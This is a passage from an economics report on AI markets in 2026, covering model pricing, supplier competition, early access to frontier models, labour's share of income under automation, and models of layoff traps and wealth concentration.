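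### Control of data

A supplier could also stay ahead because it has data that its rivals lack. Gans (2024), in *Market Power in Artificial Intelligence*, separates three markets:

- **Training data** is what a developer uses to build a model. It mainly affects entry. A firm could sell copies of its data at almost no cost and still have the original, but it may refuse because the buyer could become a rival.
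- **Input data** is what a model needs for each new prediction, such as today's demand for a product. It mainly affects how hard existing firms compete. Some firms share it voluntarily, but they share less when they have more market power.
- **Predictions** are what the customer buys. Advertising platforms, for example, sell predictions about which people will want a product.

Market power fades if firms can buy the data they lack and otherwise lasts, according to progress.org's summary, *Market Power in Artificial Intelligence (Gans, 2024/2026)*. A company strong in all three markets may be especially hard to challenge, because a rival might have to enter all of them at once.

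In a talk on the paper, Gans described a model by Prat and Valletti that shows how advertising platforms can help an incumbent shut out a newcomer. Suppose the incumbent earns $10 million alone, but only $3 million if a newcomer reaches its customers and also earns $3 million. Keeping the newcomer out is worth $7 million to the incumbent. The newcomer would pay up to $3 million for an advert, so the incumbent has to pay about that much on every platform to outbid it. That costs $6 million with two platforms, which is worthwhile, but $9 million with three, so the newcomer gets in. If people start to find products mainly through AI assistants, newcomers will similarly benefit from there being several assistants.

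Gans's survey organises theories but does not measure anyone's market power. The lead in language models has often passed from one company to another, which suggests that training data has not yet given any of them a lasting advantage. Records of how customers use a model may matter more as AI takes on longer tasks, because the supplier with the most customers has the most records to learn from.

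### Prices and quality in late 2026

Competition between model developers has been strong so far. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* reports that the quality-adjusted price of using language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. The number of developers rose from 9 to 47 over the same period. Eight of them now offer the best performance available at a particular price, compared with two developers three years ago, and they usually hold that position for only a few months.

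Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found that the price of matching the best models of 2023 had fallen about a thousandfold by late 2025. Yet the average price that customers paid per token hardly changed, probably because they moved to better models. Bills can rise even when the price per token falls. If it drops by 80% but an AI agent uses ten times as many tokens on a task as a simple chatbot did, the task costs twice as much.

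Open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar test scores, but they handled less than 30% of the tokens in the study. Switching costs are one possible reason. About half of firms used only one model by mid-2025, and most of the others did over 90% of their work with one. MIT Sloan describes research estimating that firms could save about $25 billion a year by moving to open models, before counting the cost of the move. But the usage data came mainly from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can easily switch among hundreds of models through one connection. Many customers therefore probably see a difference in quality that the tests don't measure.

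By December 2026, the gap in quality depended heavily on the task. Amazon (2026) published these scores when it released its open-weight model, Ergo. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China, was the leading open-weight model on the tests that Ergo did not win.

| Test | Ergo | Mistral Large 4 | Best open-weight model | Best closed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional work (GDPval-AA) | 86.2 | 86.7 | 89.0 | 90.8 |
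| Public coding test (DeepSWE) | 74.2 | 59.1 | 77.9 | 75.2 |
| Amazon's own coding tasks | 65.4 | 39.4 | 65.4 | 85.3 |
| Science (Terminal-Bench Science) | 21.3 | 3.1 | 35.7 | 70.2 |
| Amazon's very long tasks | 20.5 | 7.5 | 20.5 | 72.6 |

Suppose each score is the chance of success, success is worth $100, and the open-weight model costs $2. On the public coding test, the supplier of the best closed model could not charge anything, because the open-weight model does slightly better for $2. The supplier could charge up to about $22 on Amazon's own coding tasks and about $54 on the very long tasks.

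Other closed models lower these limits. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 72.6 on the very long tasks and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 44.9, so Anthropic could charge at most about $28 more than OpenAI. A newcomer therefore has many suppliers to choose from for ordinary tasks, but very few if it needs an AI to work alone on long projects.

Ergo costs $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens (Fried 2026, *Amazon is entering the AI price wars*). Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, costs $0.70 and $2.10 (杨 2026, *Mistral AI 开放 Large 4 模型权重*). But price per token is an incomplete guide to value. Mistral reports that its model matched another leading open-weight model on one set of coding tasks while using 47% fewer tokens. In a blind comparison of code, human graders preferred Claude Opus 5.5 to Mistral's model on 78% of prompts.

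This competition depends on companies giving away models that cost a lot to build. Amazon can afford to because it also rents out the computers that run them. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) estimates that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its costs, so developers must be counting on longer-term benefits. If those don't appear, developers may stop giving away new models. Customers could keep the ones they had downloaded, but these would fall further behind the best closed models.

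Open-weight licences can also restrict how a model is used. Businesses can use Mistral Large 4 for free, but a cloud company that wants to sell access to it needs a separate licence from Mistral. Small firms without their own hardware could therefore have fewer places to rent the model.

### What suppliers earn and what they spend

Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times as much as a year earlier. But the company made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the previous quarter, according to its securities filing, as reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

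Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to short-term computing contracts, which cost much more than long-term ones. Its costs also included $2 billion for matching employees' charitable donations, without which it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Excluding the donations and share-based pay, its operating margin fell from 19% to 15%.

These accounts show that Anthropic does not keep most of what customers pay. It may still have pricing power, because a growing company can charge high prices and spend the money on expansion. Price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, less than 4% of third-quarter sales. Competition was therefore affecting its prices, but had not forced cuts close to the 90% discount on open-weight models.

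AI companies pass much of the money on to the companies that supply their computing. Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, with $70 billion due within 12 months, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would take in $68 billion a year, so it needs to keep growing to pay these bills and its other costs. The $895.4 billion excludes a further $150–175 billion in estimated computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

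Suppose a customer pays $17 for a task, and the model's developer pays $12 of that to a cloud company. The developer has $5 left for research, staff and profit. If several cloud companies compete for the developer's business but all buy their chips from one manufacturer, that manufacturer can take much of the $12.

The OECD cites estimates that Nvidia had 90% of the market for the main type of AI chip in 2023, and that three companies had 74% of the cloud market. Those figures are old, and Amazon now runs Ergo on chips it designed itself. Still, the high price of short-term computing in Anthropic's filing is a sign that capacity was scarce in 2026, which gives its owners more bargaining power. The five largest US technology companies spent $400 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, and forecasts for 2026 put the total at $660 billion.

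Amazon can earn money whether a customer chooses Anthropic's models or Ergo, the cheaper alternative Amazon now offers. It has invested in Anthropic, rents computers to it and sells access to its models.

Developers also have to recover the cost of training. If a model costs $10 billion to develop and earns $1 a task above its running costs, it has to complete 10 billion tasks to break even, and a better model may replace it within months. Prices close to running costs are good for customers, but they could drive developers out of business until the survivors can charge more. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, describe fierce competition among the leading developers but stress how much these firms depend on computing, data and talent, which few newcomers can afford.

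Users may be getting more of the benefit than any of these companies. According to stevenc81's *What AI is actually worth*, Stanford researchers estimated that Americans gained about $97 billion from generative AI in 2024, while its suppliers earned about $7 billion in US revenue. stevenc81 argues that the $97 billion figure is five to ten times too high. Even a tenth of it, $9.7 billion, would exceed the suppliers' revenue. But the estimate covers people's own use of tools such as ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence of how firms and their AI suppliers divide the savings from replacing employees.

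### Who gets the best models first?

A low price does not help a newcomer that cannot get access to the model. In October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon topped the rankings of Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, while only selected users could use it. Anthropic had earlier restricted its Mythos models to a small group of companies because of cybersecurity risks.

AI suppliers can have a good reason to give large companies early access to a model. If the model can find serious flaws in software, the firms whose software most people use should have time to fix them before attackers get the same model. But these firms are usually incumbents. The OECD warns that selective access can favour large companies in cloud computing, operating systems, cybersecurity and finance, and that early partnerships can make it harder for customers to switch later.

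Suppose an incumbent has the best model and offers clients work worth $100, while a newcomer has the second-best model and offers work worth $85. The incumbent can charge up to $15 more than the newcomer and still win the client. If both had the same model, neither would have this advantage, however much the supplier charged them for it.

The advantage of early access may be brief, since leading models seldom stay ahead for long. It will last longer if the incumbent uses that time to sign long contracts or build products that newcomers cannot easily copy. The OECD presents this as a risk and does not measure how much business has moved to incumbents because of early access. Giving access to a few security teams would also matter much less than giving it to a company's whole product division.

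### When a supplier becomes a competitor

An AI supplier can also compete with the firms that use its models by selling directly to their customers. Most firms that sell products built on generative AI rely on outside models, so this risk affects many newcomers.

Suppose a startup sells a legal research tool for $50 a month per user. It pays its AI supplier $20, of which $8 covers the supplier's running costs, and has other costs of $15. The supplier then launches its own version, with the same $15 of other costs.

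| Monthly price of the tool | Startup's profit per user | Supplier's profit per user if it sells the AI to the startup | Supplier's profit per user if it sells its own tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $15 | $12 | $27 |
| $40 | $5 | $12 | $17 |
| $35 | $0 | $12 | $12 |

At any price between $35 and $50, the supplier earns more from its own tool than from selling AI to the startup. At $35, the startup earns nothing, while the supplier still makes $12. But the supplier has a reason to hold back, because other startups may move to a rival supplier if they expect the same treatment.

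The danger is greater if the supplier also controls how customers find or buy software. Athey and Scott Morton warn that even an efficient AI product may then struggle to reach users. For example, a company that owns a widely used office program could include its own AI tool at no extra charge. The OECD points out that such bundling can weaken competition even while the price of AI models falls.

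The startup's best protection is being able to switch models. With an open-weight model that cost $2 per user, it would still make $18 at a price of $35, provided the cheaper model did the work well enough for its clients.

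## Would existing wealth count for more or less if AI replaced most labour?

A founder who replaces seven of ten employees with AI still needs the other three, and investors still need the founder. AI that could do nearly all work would end both kinds of dependence. Existing wealth could therefore lose leverage while AI makes expertise cheap, then gain leverage if AI can do nearly all work without people.

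### Founders and investors at each stage

Suppose a startup will be worth $10 million more than it costs, and its founder and investor split the surplus evenly.

| | Founder could get alone | Investor could get without the founder | Founder's part | Investor's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $0 | $0 | $5 million | $5 million |
| AI makes expertise cheap | $4 million | $0 | $7 million | $3 million |
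| AI can do all the work | $0 | $9.5 million | $0.25 million | $9.75 million |

In the second row, the founder could start a smaller version of the company from savings. In the third, the investor could pay for AI to run the whole company. The founder could use the same AI but would face AI-run rivals with far more computing power, so starting a company without the investor would no longer be worth anything.

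The change could reach some industries before others. AI might run an online shop without human help years before it can run a hospital, and in that case investors would gain leverage over shop founders first.

### Can money buy talent?

In *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, L Rudolf L (2024) argues that money is surprisingly bad at buying talent. Exceptional people are rare and hard for non-experts to identify, and many care more about their own projects than about a high salary. Newcomers can therefore beat richer rivals, as the Wright brothers did when they flew before Samuel Langley's well-funded team.

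The essay's modern example is SpaceX, which overtook Blue Origin, the rocket company Jeff Bezos had started two years earlier. That comparison is less convincing because SpaceX also had investors, government contracts and paying customers.

AI that replaced labour would remove these obstacles. Once one AI system proved to be a brilliant researcher, anyone who could pay for the computing could run a copy and have it work on whatever they wanted. A venture capital fund could start hundreds of AI-run companies without looking for founders. Investors could then buy the talent that had been newcomers' only advantage over them.

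L Rudolf L agrees with the optimistic argument about cheap expertise that today's AI makes it easier to start a company, but predicts that the benefit to newcomers will be temporary.

A hypothetical example shows when the benefit might end. A newcomer with an outstanding team and $10 million competes with an established firm that has an ordinary team and $100 million.

| | Newcomer's progress per $1 million | Established firm's progress per $1 million | Newcomer's total | Established firm's total |
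|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 20 | 1 | 200 | 100 |
| AI triples both teams' productivity | 60 | 3 | 600 | 300 |
| AI helps the ordinary team more | 60 | 10 | 600 | 1,000 |
| AI does all the work | 100 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

In the third row, the established firm wins even though people still do much of the work and the newcomer's team is six times as productive. If AI narrows differences in skill, wealth could therefore start to count for more well before full automation. Chen and Meng (2026), in *When AI Levels the Playing Field*, describe a similar pattern in which generative AI reduces skill differences within tasks while value moves towards complementary assets that few people own.

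Critics have replied that rich companies often lose even with plenty of talent. Google's researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and Google had its own chips, data centres and billions of users. Yet OpenAI, a much smaller company, was the first to turn the technology into a hugely popular chatbot. This suggests that large firms have weaknesses that better staff would not fix, such as slow decisions and a reluctance to threaten old products. AI employees might not fix them either if the same managers stayed in charge. But humans did the research in this example, so it is weak evidence about a contest in which both sides can buy identical AI researchers.

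Critics also point out that the effect would depend on the type of asset. If labour stopped being scarce, value would move to whatever still limited production, perhaps electricity, chip factories or rare minerals. The owner of a refinery for rare earth metals might become far richer while the owner of a fleet of ice cream vans gained nothing. Retailers could lose if their customers lost their wages. Some of today's rich would then fall behind others, but people without assets would not benefit.

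### How more capital changes labour's share

Whether capital owners as a group gain depends on how easily capital can replace labour, which is measured by the elasticity of substitution, *s*. In an example from Albrecht's *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), if wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of equipment and firms respond by using 20% more equipment per worker, *s* is 2.

The same number shows what happens when capital becomes more plentiful. If capital per worker rises by 1%, the return on each unit of capital falls by about 1/*s* per cent relative to wages. Owners have 1% more capital but earn relatively less on each unit, so their income relative to workers' changes by 1 − 1/*s* per cent. For changes of any size,

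capital income / labour income = c × (K/L)^((s − 1)/s)

where *K* is the amount of capital, *L* is the amount of labour and *c* is a constant that depends on technology. If *s* is below 1, more capital raises labour's share of income. If *s* is above 1, it lowers it.

The table starts with a total income of 100, of which workers get 60. It holds technology and the number of workers fixed and assumes competitive markets.

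| | Total income | Labour income | Capital income | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Capital doubles, *s* = 0.5 | 125 | 94 | 31 | 75% |
| Capital doubles, *s* = 1 | 132 | 79 | 53 | 60% |
| Capital doubles, *s* = 2 | 136 | 70 | 66 | 51% |
| Capital grows a hundredfold, *s* = 2 | 2,116 | 276 | 1,840 | 13% |

When *s* is 0.5, doubling the capital stock reduces owners' total income from it. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compare this to a desert where a few people own the water. One owner who digs another well earns more, but if all of them keep digging, water becomes so cheap that their combined income falls.

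Workers' pay rises in every row. Even in the last, workers earn more than four times as much as at the start, while owners earn 46 times as much. Wealth can therefore become far more important than work without anyone becoming poorer.

*Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, December 2025) uses this reasoning to revise the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to grow because rich people save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think this was wrong about the past because capital needed workers, so returns fell and wages rose as the rich accumulated more capital. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital in the United States does not easily replace labour.

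They expect advanced AI and robots to break that link. If machines no longer need people to operate them, adding more machines does not make workers scarcer or more valuable. Capital's share of income then rises towards 100%, and without heavy redistribution nearly everything eventually belongs to the people who were richest at the start, or to their heirs. Among them, those who save most and invest for the long term gain the most.

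Under their definition of full automation, some people could still have jobs, and those jobs could pay well. The definition requires only that every good and service have a machine-made version or close substitute, and that there be plenty of capital to produce them.

### How far could labour's share fall?

Albrecht accepts that AI could make capital a better substitute for labour and raise capital's share of income. But even if that share rose from 40% to 70%, labour would still receive 30%. Labour's share would reach zero only if machines could replace people perfectly at everything, or if capital kept growing without limit relative to labour.

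People add capital only while it earns enough to cover depreciation and give savers the return they want for putting off spending. Depreciation is the value that equipment loses as it wears out or becomes obsolete. Albrecht puts the return savers want at 3–5% a year. If savers want 3% and equipment loses 5% of its value each year, capital has to earn at least 8%.

The next table applies this condition to the same economy with *s* = 2. Its capital is worth three years of total income and so earns 13.3% a year before depreciation.

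| Return needed to keep adding capital | Capital grows to | Labour share settles at |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.9 times its starting level | 47% |
| 8% | 9 times | 33% |
| 6% | 144 times | 11% |
| 5% | No limit | Falls towards zero |

The last row differs from the others because the return in this economy never falls below 5.3%, however much capital there is. A small change in the required return therefore determines whether labour keeps a modest share of income or almost none.

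Fast progress in AI lets new equipment earn more, but it also makes last year's equipment obsolete. Albrecht suggests that the most advanced AI hardware could lose 30% of its value a year. To give savers the 3% return they want, that hardware would have to earn 33% a year forever, even after investors had built enormous amounts of it.

Robots that build robots might earn the required return at first. A factory that could produce a complete copy of itself each year would earn roughly 100% a year before depreciation. But it would need land, energy and materials, and its return would fall if these became scarce. Nobody yet knows whether it would fall below the required level.

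Albrecht has a strong objection to the claim that owners will eventually receive nearly all income. But Albrecht allows that capital's share might settle at 70% or 80%, which would make inherited assets far more important than they are today.

### Would people still pay for human work?

Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, argues in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* that people will keep creating new kinds of work. In 1810, 81% of the US population worked in agriculture, compared with 1% two centuries later. People in 1810 could not have imagined most of the jobs that replaced farming.

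But farm machinery left plenty of work that only people could do, which would not be true of AI that could also do each new job as soon as it appeared. The history of farming is therefore good evidence about cheap expertise but weak evidence about full automation.

Thompson also argues that people may want something because a person made it, which could still hold under full automation. A listener may prefer a human podcaster, mistakes included, to a flawless machine.

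Trammell examined this possibility in a later paper, Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). In its main example, a person's satisfaction is

10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where *K* is now the quantity of machine-made goods and *L* is the quantity of human work that the person buys. Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human work only 1. But each extra machine-made item adds less than the one before, and the amount of human work available per person hardly grows.

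If *L* stays at 1, people spend 9% of their budget on human work when *K* is 1, 52% when *K* is 5 and 99% when *K* is 10. Even a mild taste for human work could therefore give labour nearly all income once everything else was abundant. Human work would be a luxury in the economic sense, because rich people would spend a larger share of their budgets on it than poor people.

Trammell still expects labour's share to fall in the long run, for several reasons:

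- **Other things stay scarce.** People can compete for beaches, land and patented products as well as for human performers.
- **Some spending has no natural limit.** In a lawsuit or a war, each side may want to outspend the other however much both already have. Some people would also always want more money for charity or for a longer life.
- **Human work takes up customers' time.** Once machine-made entertainment is good enough, someone might turn down a human concert even if the ticket were free.
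- **Companies invent substitutes.** Coca-Cola's original drink made up more than half of US soda sales in 1940 and less than a fifth recently, although the company could make as much or as little of it as it liked. New drinks took the rest.

Recent US history supports the last point. Trammell cites Hubmer's finding that richer Americans spend a larger share of their budgets on labour-intensive goods and services. Labour's share of income still fell as the country got richer, because technology kept creating new uses for capital.

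But how people choose between drinks may be a poor guide to how they value human company. Someone who switches sodas still gets a cold, sweet drink, whereas a patient who wants comfort from a person may not accept a machine at all. Trammell acknowledges that the taste for human work might be strong enough to keep labour's share high. The part of the economy that most obviously depends on that taste is now small. Arts, entertainment and recreation account for 1.1% of US output, and wages in that sector account for less than 0.6% of US output.

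The effect on workers also depends on which kinds of human work stay in demand. One podcaster can entertain millions of people, so demand for human podcasters could make a few of them rich and leave everyone else without a job. A carer can look after only a few people at a time, so demand for human carers could employ many. Labour as a whole could therefore keep a reasonable share of income while most workers lost their bargaining power, or it could keep its bargaining power mainly in care, teaching and other services that a person has to provide individually.

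### The US labour share in 2026

Labour's share of US income was already at a record low in 2026. Pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, according to Commerce Department figures reported in Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). The year was on track to be the only one since 1929 in which employees received less than half. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that corporate profits reached a record share in the same quarter.

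The level depends on the definition. The 2025 figures below are calculated from the official accounts in the Federal Reserve's *IMA Tables* (2026). The figure for early 2026 comes from Daily Tidings' *Oregon Paychecks Fall Behind*, which uses Bureau of Economic Analysis data. The last row comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*.

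| Measure | Quarter | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|
| Pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income | Third quarter of 2025 | 51.4% |
| Same | First quarter of 2026 | 51.0% |
| Same | Third quarter of 2026 | 49.6% |
| Pay and benefits as a share of income after depreciation | Third quarter of 2025 | 61.6% |
| Labour share of output in the business sector outside farming | Second quarter of 2026 | 52.8% |

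Labour's share is higher when measured after depreciation, because that measure leaves out the money firms need to replace worn-out equipment, which is not really available to owners or workers. Between early 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, labour's share fell by a little under half a percentage point both before and after depreciation, so faster depreciation does not explain the fall over that period.

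The drop of almost two points over the following year is large, although data revisions could change it. Several things besides AI could have contributed.

The Bureau of Economic Analysis found that consumer prices rose at an annual rate of 5.3% in the second quarter of 2026, or 3.6% excluding food and energy. If a firm's revenue rises by 5% because of higher prices and its wage bill rises by only 3%, a labour share of 60% falls to 58.9% without any change in technology. Annualised profits rose by $400.9 billion in the second quarter, after rising by $74.4 billion in the first. Energy producers, for instance, can earn much more without hiring anyone when prices go up.

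In August, Reuters' *US workers' share of GDP skids to fresh record low* (2026) linked the fall to output growing faster than wages. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reported that output per hour rose by only 2.1% over the year to the third quarter. Even if workers had received none of that gain, a share of 51.4% would have fallen to about 50.3%, so productivity growth alone, whatever caused it, probably cannot explain the whole fall.

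The measure can also miss people who still earn their living by working. If an employee who earns $100,000 becomes self-employed and earns the same, measured pay and benefits fall by $100,000. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure includes an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their labour, and it is also at a record low, so self-employment cannot be the main explanation.

AI could have lowered labour's share without replacing many workers. A boom in data centres brings large profits to chip manufacturers, which employ few people for each dollar they earn. In that case, labour's share would have fallen because AI is expensive to build, and the share might recover when the boom ends.

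The formula also implies that building more data centres should raise labour's share if *s* is still below 1, as most estimates suggest. A fall would then have to come from something else, such as technology that takes over workers' tasks or firms that charge higher prices relative to their costs. The evidence for AI's role would be stronger if labour's share fell more in the industries that use AI most and output per hour also grew faster there.

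### Who would own the capital?

A higher capital share would matter less for inequality if everyone owned similar amounts of capital. Trammell and Patel report that the richest 1% of American households owned 54% of the public shares held by households in 2023, the next 9% owned another 39%, and the poorer half owned 1%. Many people in the poorer half have some wealth, but about half of their wealth is in housing, and an ordinary house is of little use for producing AI, robots or energy.

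Wealth gaps could persist or widen even if AI gave everyone roughly equally good investment advice. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises L Rudolf L's argument that all wealth would then grow at the same rate, freezing today's gaps. Trammell and Patel think the gaps would widen, because rich people would still save more and have access to better investments.

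In the next table, one person starts with $10,000 and another with $10 million, or 1,000 times as much. Neither has any wages.

| Over 30 years | $10,000 becomes | $10 million becomes | Richer person has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both earn 10% a year and spend none of it | $174,000 | $174 million | 1,000 times as much |
| Richer person earns 12% instead | $174,000 | $300 million | 1,700 times as much |
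| Both earn 10%, but poorer person spends four-fifths of it | $18,000 | $174 million | 9,600 times as much |

Saving makes the biggest difference. An investment of $10,000 that earns 10% brings in $1,000 a year, which is too little to live on. Without wages, someone with only that much would probably have to spend all of the return and some of the original sum. Today, people can leave small savings invested because they live on their wages.

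Wealthy people's better access to investments matters too. If investigating a private company properly costs $500,000, that is 0.5% of a $100 million fund but five times the savings of someone with $100,000. Private firms' share of US corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%, so ordinary savers can buy directly into a smaller part of the economy than before. Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public, but its early investors had a better chance to profit from its growth than the public did.

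AI could narrow this gap by investigating a company for much less than $500,000 and by helping small investors pool their money. Trammell and Patel consider this possible but doubt that small investors would ever catch up completely.

Newcomers who had not yet saved anything would have the least chance to catch up. Young people now build wealth from wages, and founders and early employees sometimes make fortunes without starting rich. Full automation would close both routes, so a young person's position would depend mostly on gifts and inheritance. Poorer countries would face a similar problem. Many have grown quickly by combining imported equipment with plentiful labour, but that labour would no longer be an advantage if the equipment could run without workers.

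All of this assumes that ownership keeps its current meaning. Thompson finds it odd to imagine AI that can do everything but still obeys human owners under the property law of 2025. Zvi, in *Dos Capital*, makes the same objection at greater length, and adds that if AI systems could own property, they might earn the best returns and end up with most of the capital.

These are good reasons not to treat a large investment account as a guarantee of future power. They offer little reassurance to people without wealth, who would need a government or somebody else to share the proceeds with them. Thompson is more hopeful about that, and asks whether it would matter who owned the robots if the robots met everyone's material needs. Ownership might not affect people's material comfort, but it would affect their bargaining power, because a person who depended on the robots' owners and had nothing the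 owners needed would have no outside option.

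## Which incentives concentrate the gains, and which rules would spread them?

Whether the gains from AI spread depends partly on the incentives of firms, owners and governments. Competing firms may cut jobs even when the cuts eventually hurt all of the firms. Owners of scarce AI infrastructure may charge high prices for access, and governments may neglect people who bring in little tax. These problems need different remedies, and a rule that eases one can make another worse.

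### Firms that lose their customers' wages

A firm that replaces workers with AI keeps all the wages it saves, but every firm that sold to those workers shares the loss of their spending. *The AI Layoff Trap* models this in an industry of identical firms. Each firm chooses what share of its jobs to automate, and each further job is harder to automate than the last.

The table applies the model's formulas to one of the paper's illustrations, scaled to a wage of $100,000. AI does the same work for $30,000, so automating a job saves $70,000 before the cost of integrating AI. Workers spend half their income in the industry, and displaced workers recover 30% of their lost pay through new jobs or benefits, so each automated job reduces the industry's sales by $35,000. With seven firms, the one that automates loses only $5,000 of those sales.

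| Number of firms | Share of jobs automated | Change in profit per original job | Workers' income per original job |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 35% | +$6,100 | $75,500 |
| Two | 53% | +$4,600 | $63,300 |
| Seven | 65% | +$1,600 | $54,500 |
| Very many | 70% | $0 | $51,000 |

In an industry with only one firm, that firm bears the whole loss of sales, so it stops automating at 35%, the level that earns its owners the most. In a very crowded industry, workers lose almost half their income and owners gain nothing. If AI saved slightly less on each job, those owners would lose too. The model therefore describes waste more than a gain for capital. It also poses a problem for the optimistic argument, because newcomers make an industry more crowded.

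Foreseeing the problem does not help the seven firms avoid it, because each firm earns more by automating another job, up to 65% automation, whatever its rivals do.

A firm's workers cannot solve the problem by bargaining either, because $30,000 of each $35,000 loss falls on the owners of rival firms. Severance pay helps a little by making automation less profitable and giving displaced workers money to spend. With seven firms, a payment of $20,000 per job would cut the excess automation from 30 percentage points to 21. Removing the excess would take $70,000 per job, the firm's entire saving from automating it.

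The firms could agree to limit their use of AI, but each would earn more by breaking the agreement, and none can easily check how much of a rival's work AI does. The agreement would probably also count as a cartel under competition law.

The model covers one industry in one period. It fixes wages and each firm's output, and assumes that owners spend none of their profits in the industry. The paper relaxes several of these assumptions. Falling wages and spending by owners shrink the excess automation but usually do not remove it. If displaced workers move to better-paid jobs, which has seldom happened soon after past layoffs, firms automate too little, because their rivals get most of the benefit of the workers' extra spending.

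The paper suggests looking for falling profits alongside mass layoffs. The United States had neither in late 2026, and corporate profits were at a record share of income. The trap is therefore a possible danger, but it does not describe the present economy.

A central bank might also replace the demand lost when automation moves income from workers to owners. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, model this shift, assuming that workers spend all their income and owners save much of theirs. If policymakers do nothing, the economy can fall into a slump even as productivity rises. If the central bank cuts interest rates enough to keep everyone employed, the same automation produces a boom. Labour's share of income still falls, but workers' total income can rise. For example, if their share drops from 60% to 50%, they earn more as long as output grows by more than 20%.

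Fornaro and Wolf see two limits to this. Early on, keeping everyone employed requires pay to fall relative to prices. Employers rarely cut wages in money terms, so prices have to rise. Later, weak spending by workers could require interest rates below zero.

### Layoffs that depend on what other firms do

In *The AI Layoff Trap*, automating is profitable for a firm whatever other firms do. In *The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026), the better choice for local service firms, such as law offices and design studios, depends on what other firms choose. A firm with a human team does better work and keeps more of each dollar of sales after paying for AI, but it has to pay the team even when business is slow. A firm without a team pays for AI only as orders come in.

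Suppose a team costs $1 million a year. After AI fees, a firm keeps 90 cents of each dollar of sales if it has a team and 40 cents if it doesn't. Clients outside the region spend $1.8 million at each firm, and local workers spend 40% of their pay on local services.

| What other firms do | Sales per firm | Profit with a team | Profit without a team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep their teams | $2.2 million | $980,000 | $880,000 |
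| Replace their teams | $1.8 million | $620,000 | $720,000 |

Each firm does best by copying the others. Each earns $980,000 if they all keep their teams and $720,000 if they all automate. Once they have all automated, a firm that rebuilt its team alone would earn $100,000 less than the rest.

Expectations matter because firms reorganise at different times and must keep to their choice for a while. Two regions with the same technology and the same number of surviving teams could move in opposite directions if firms in one expect hiring and firms in the other expect layoffs.

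The trap disappears if displaced workers quickly find other work and spend as much locally as before. Flexible wages make the trap less likely, because lower wages make teams easier to rebuild. But if AI working alone becomes nearly as good as a team, firms will automate even when everyone expects strong demand.

The trap remains even if local people own the firms, because AI fees still leave the region. This part of the argument is weaker for a country with its own AI suppliers, where some of the fees would return as spending. Banerjee and Wang do not estimate how many places are near the tipping point.

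### Does it matter who owns AI?

Tholen argues that what happens to graduates depends less on what AI can do than on who owns it and on what terms others can use it. Customers rent access to the leading models, so they depend on the owners' terms. Secret training data and intellectual property law make these models hard to copy. Tholen acknowledges that many AI developers lose money, but sees the losses as the cost of building a position that will pay later.

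This argument works better for advanced chips and computing capacity, which were still scarce in 2026, than for AI models. Cheap and open models have kept prices low for many ordinary tasks, so owning a model does not guarantee a large income. Tholen also replies that cheap AI makes workers easier to replace.

The bargaining formula supports that reply. Take the worker who produces $200,000, could earn $100,000 elsewhere and splits the surplus evenly with the employer. Suppose AI could do half of this work, worth $100,000.

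| Price of the AI | Employer's fallback | Worker's wage | Employer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $40,000 | $130,000 | $70,000 |
| $10,000 | $90,000 | $105,000 | $95,000 |

Opening access to the AI moves $25,000 from the worker to the employer, even though the employer never uses it. A newcomer who uses it saves $50,000. Cheap access can therefore help newcomers compete with incumbents while weakening labour against capital. The terms of access determine how much AI suppliers can charge, but they do not protect an employee whose skill the AI can replace.

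Some of Tholen's evidence is too early to show that AI ownership is responsible. The share of IBM's US jobs that required a degree fell from 93% in 2017 to 77% in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and US pay has lagged behind productivity since 1979.

Ownership could also affect how large the gains are. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) compares two hypothetical economies. In one, a few people own the gains, old equipment quickly becomes obsolete and workers slip into less skilled jobs. Automation leaves households there consuming less than they would without it. In the other, ownership is broader, AI raises productivity more, and consumption rises. A rough comparison with US data puts the United States near the boundary between the two. But the scenarios differ in several ways at once, and Bayraktar chose some of the most important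 numbers without estimating them, so the comparison does not show how much ownership matters by itself.

### Governments that do not need workers

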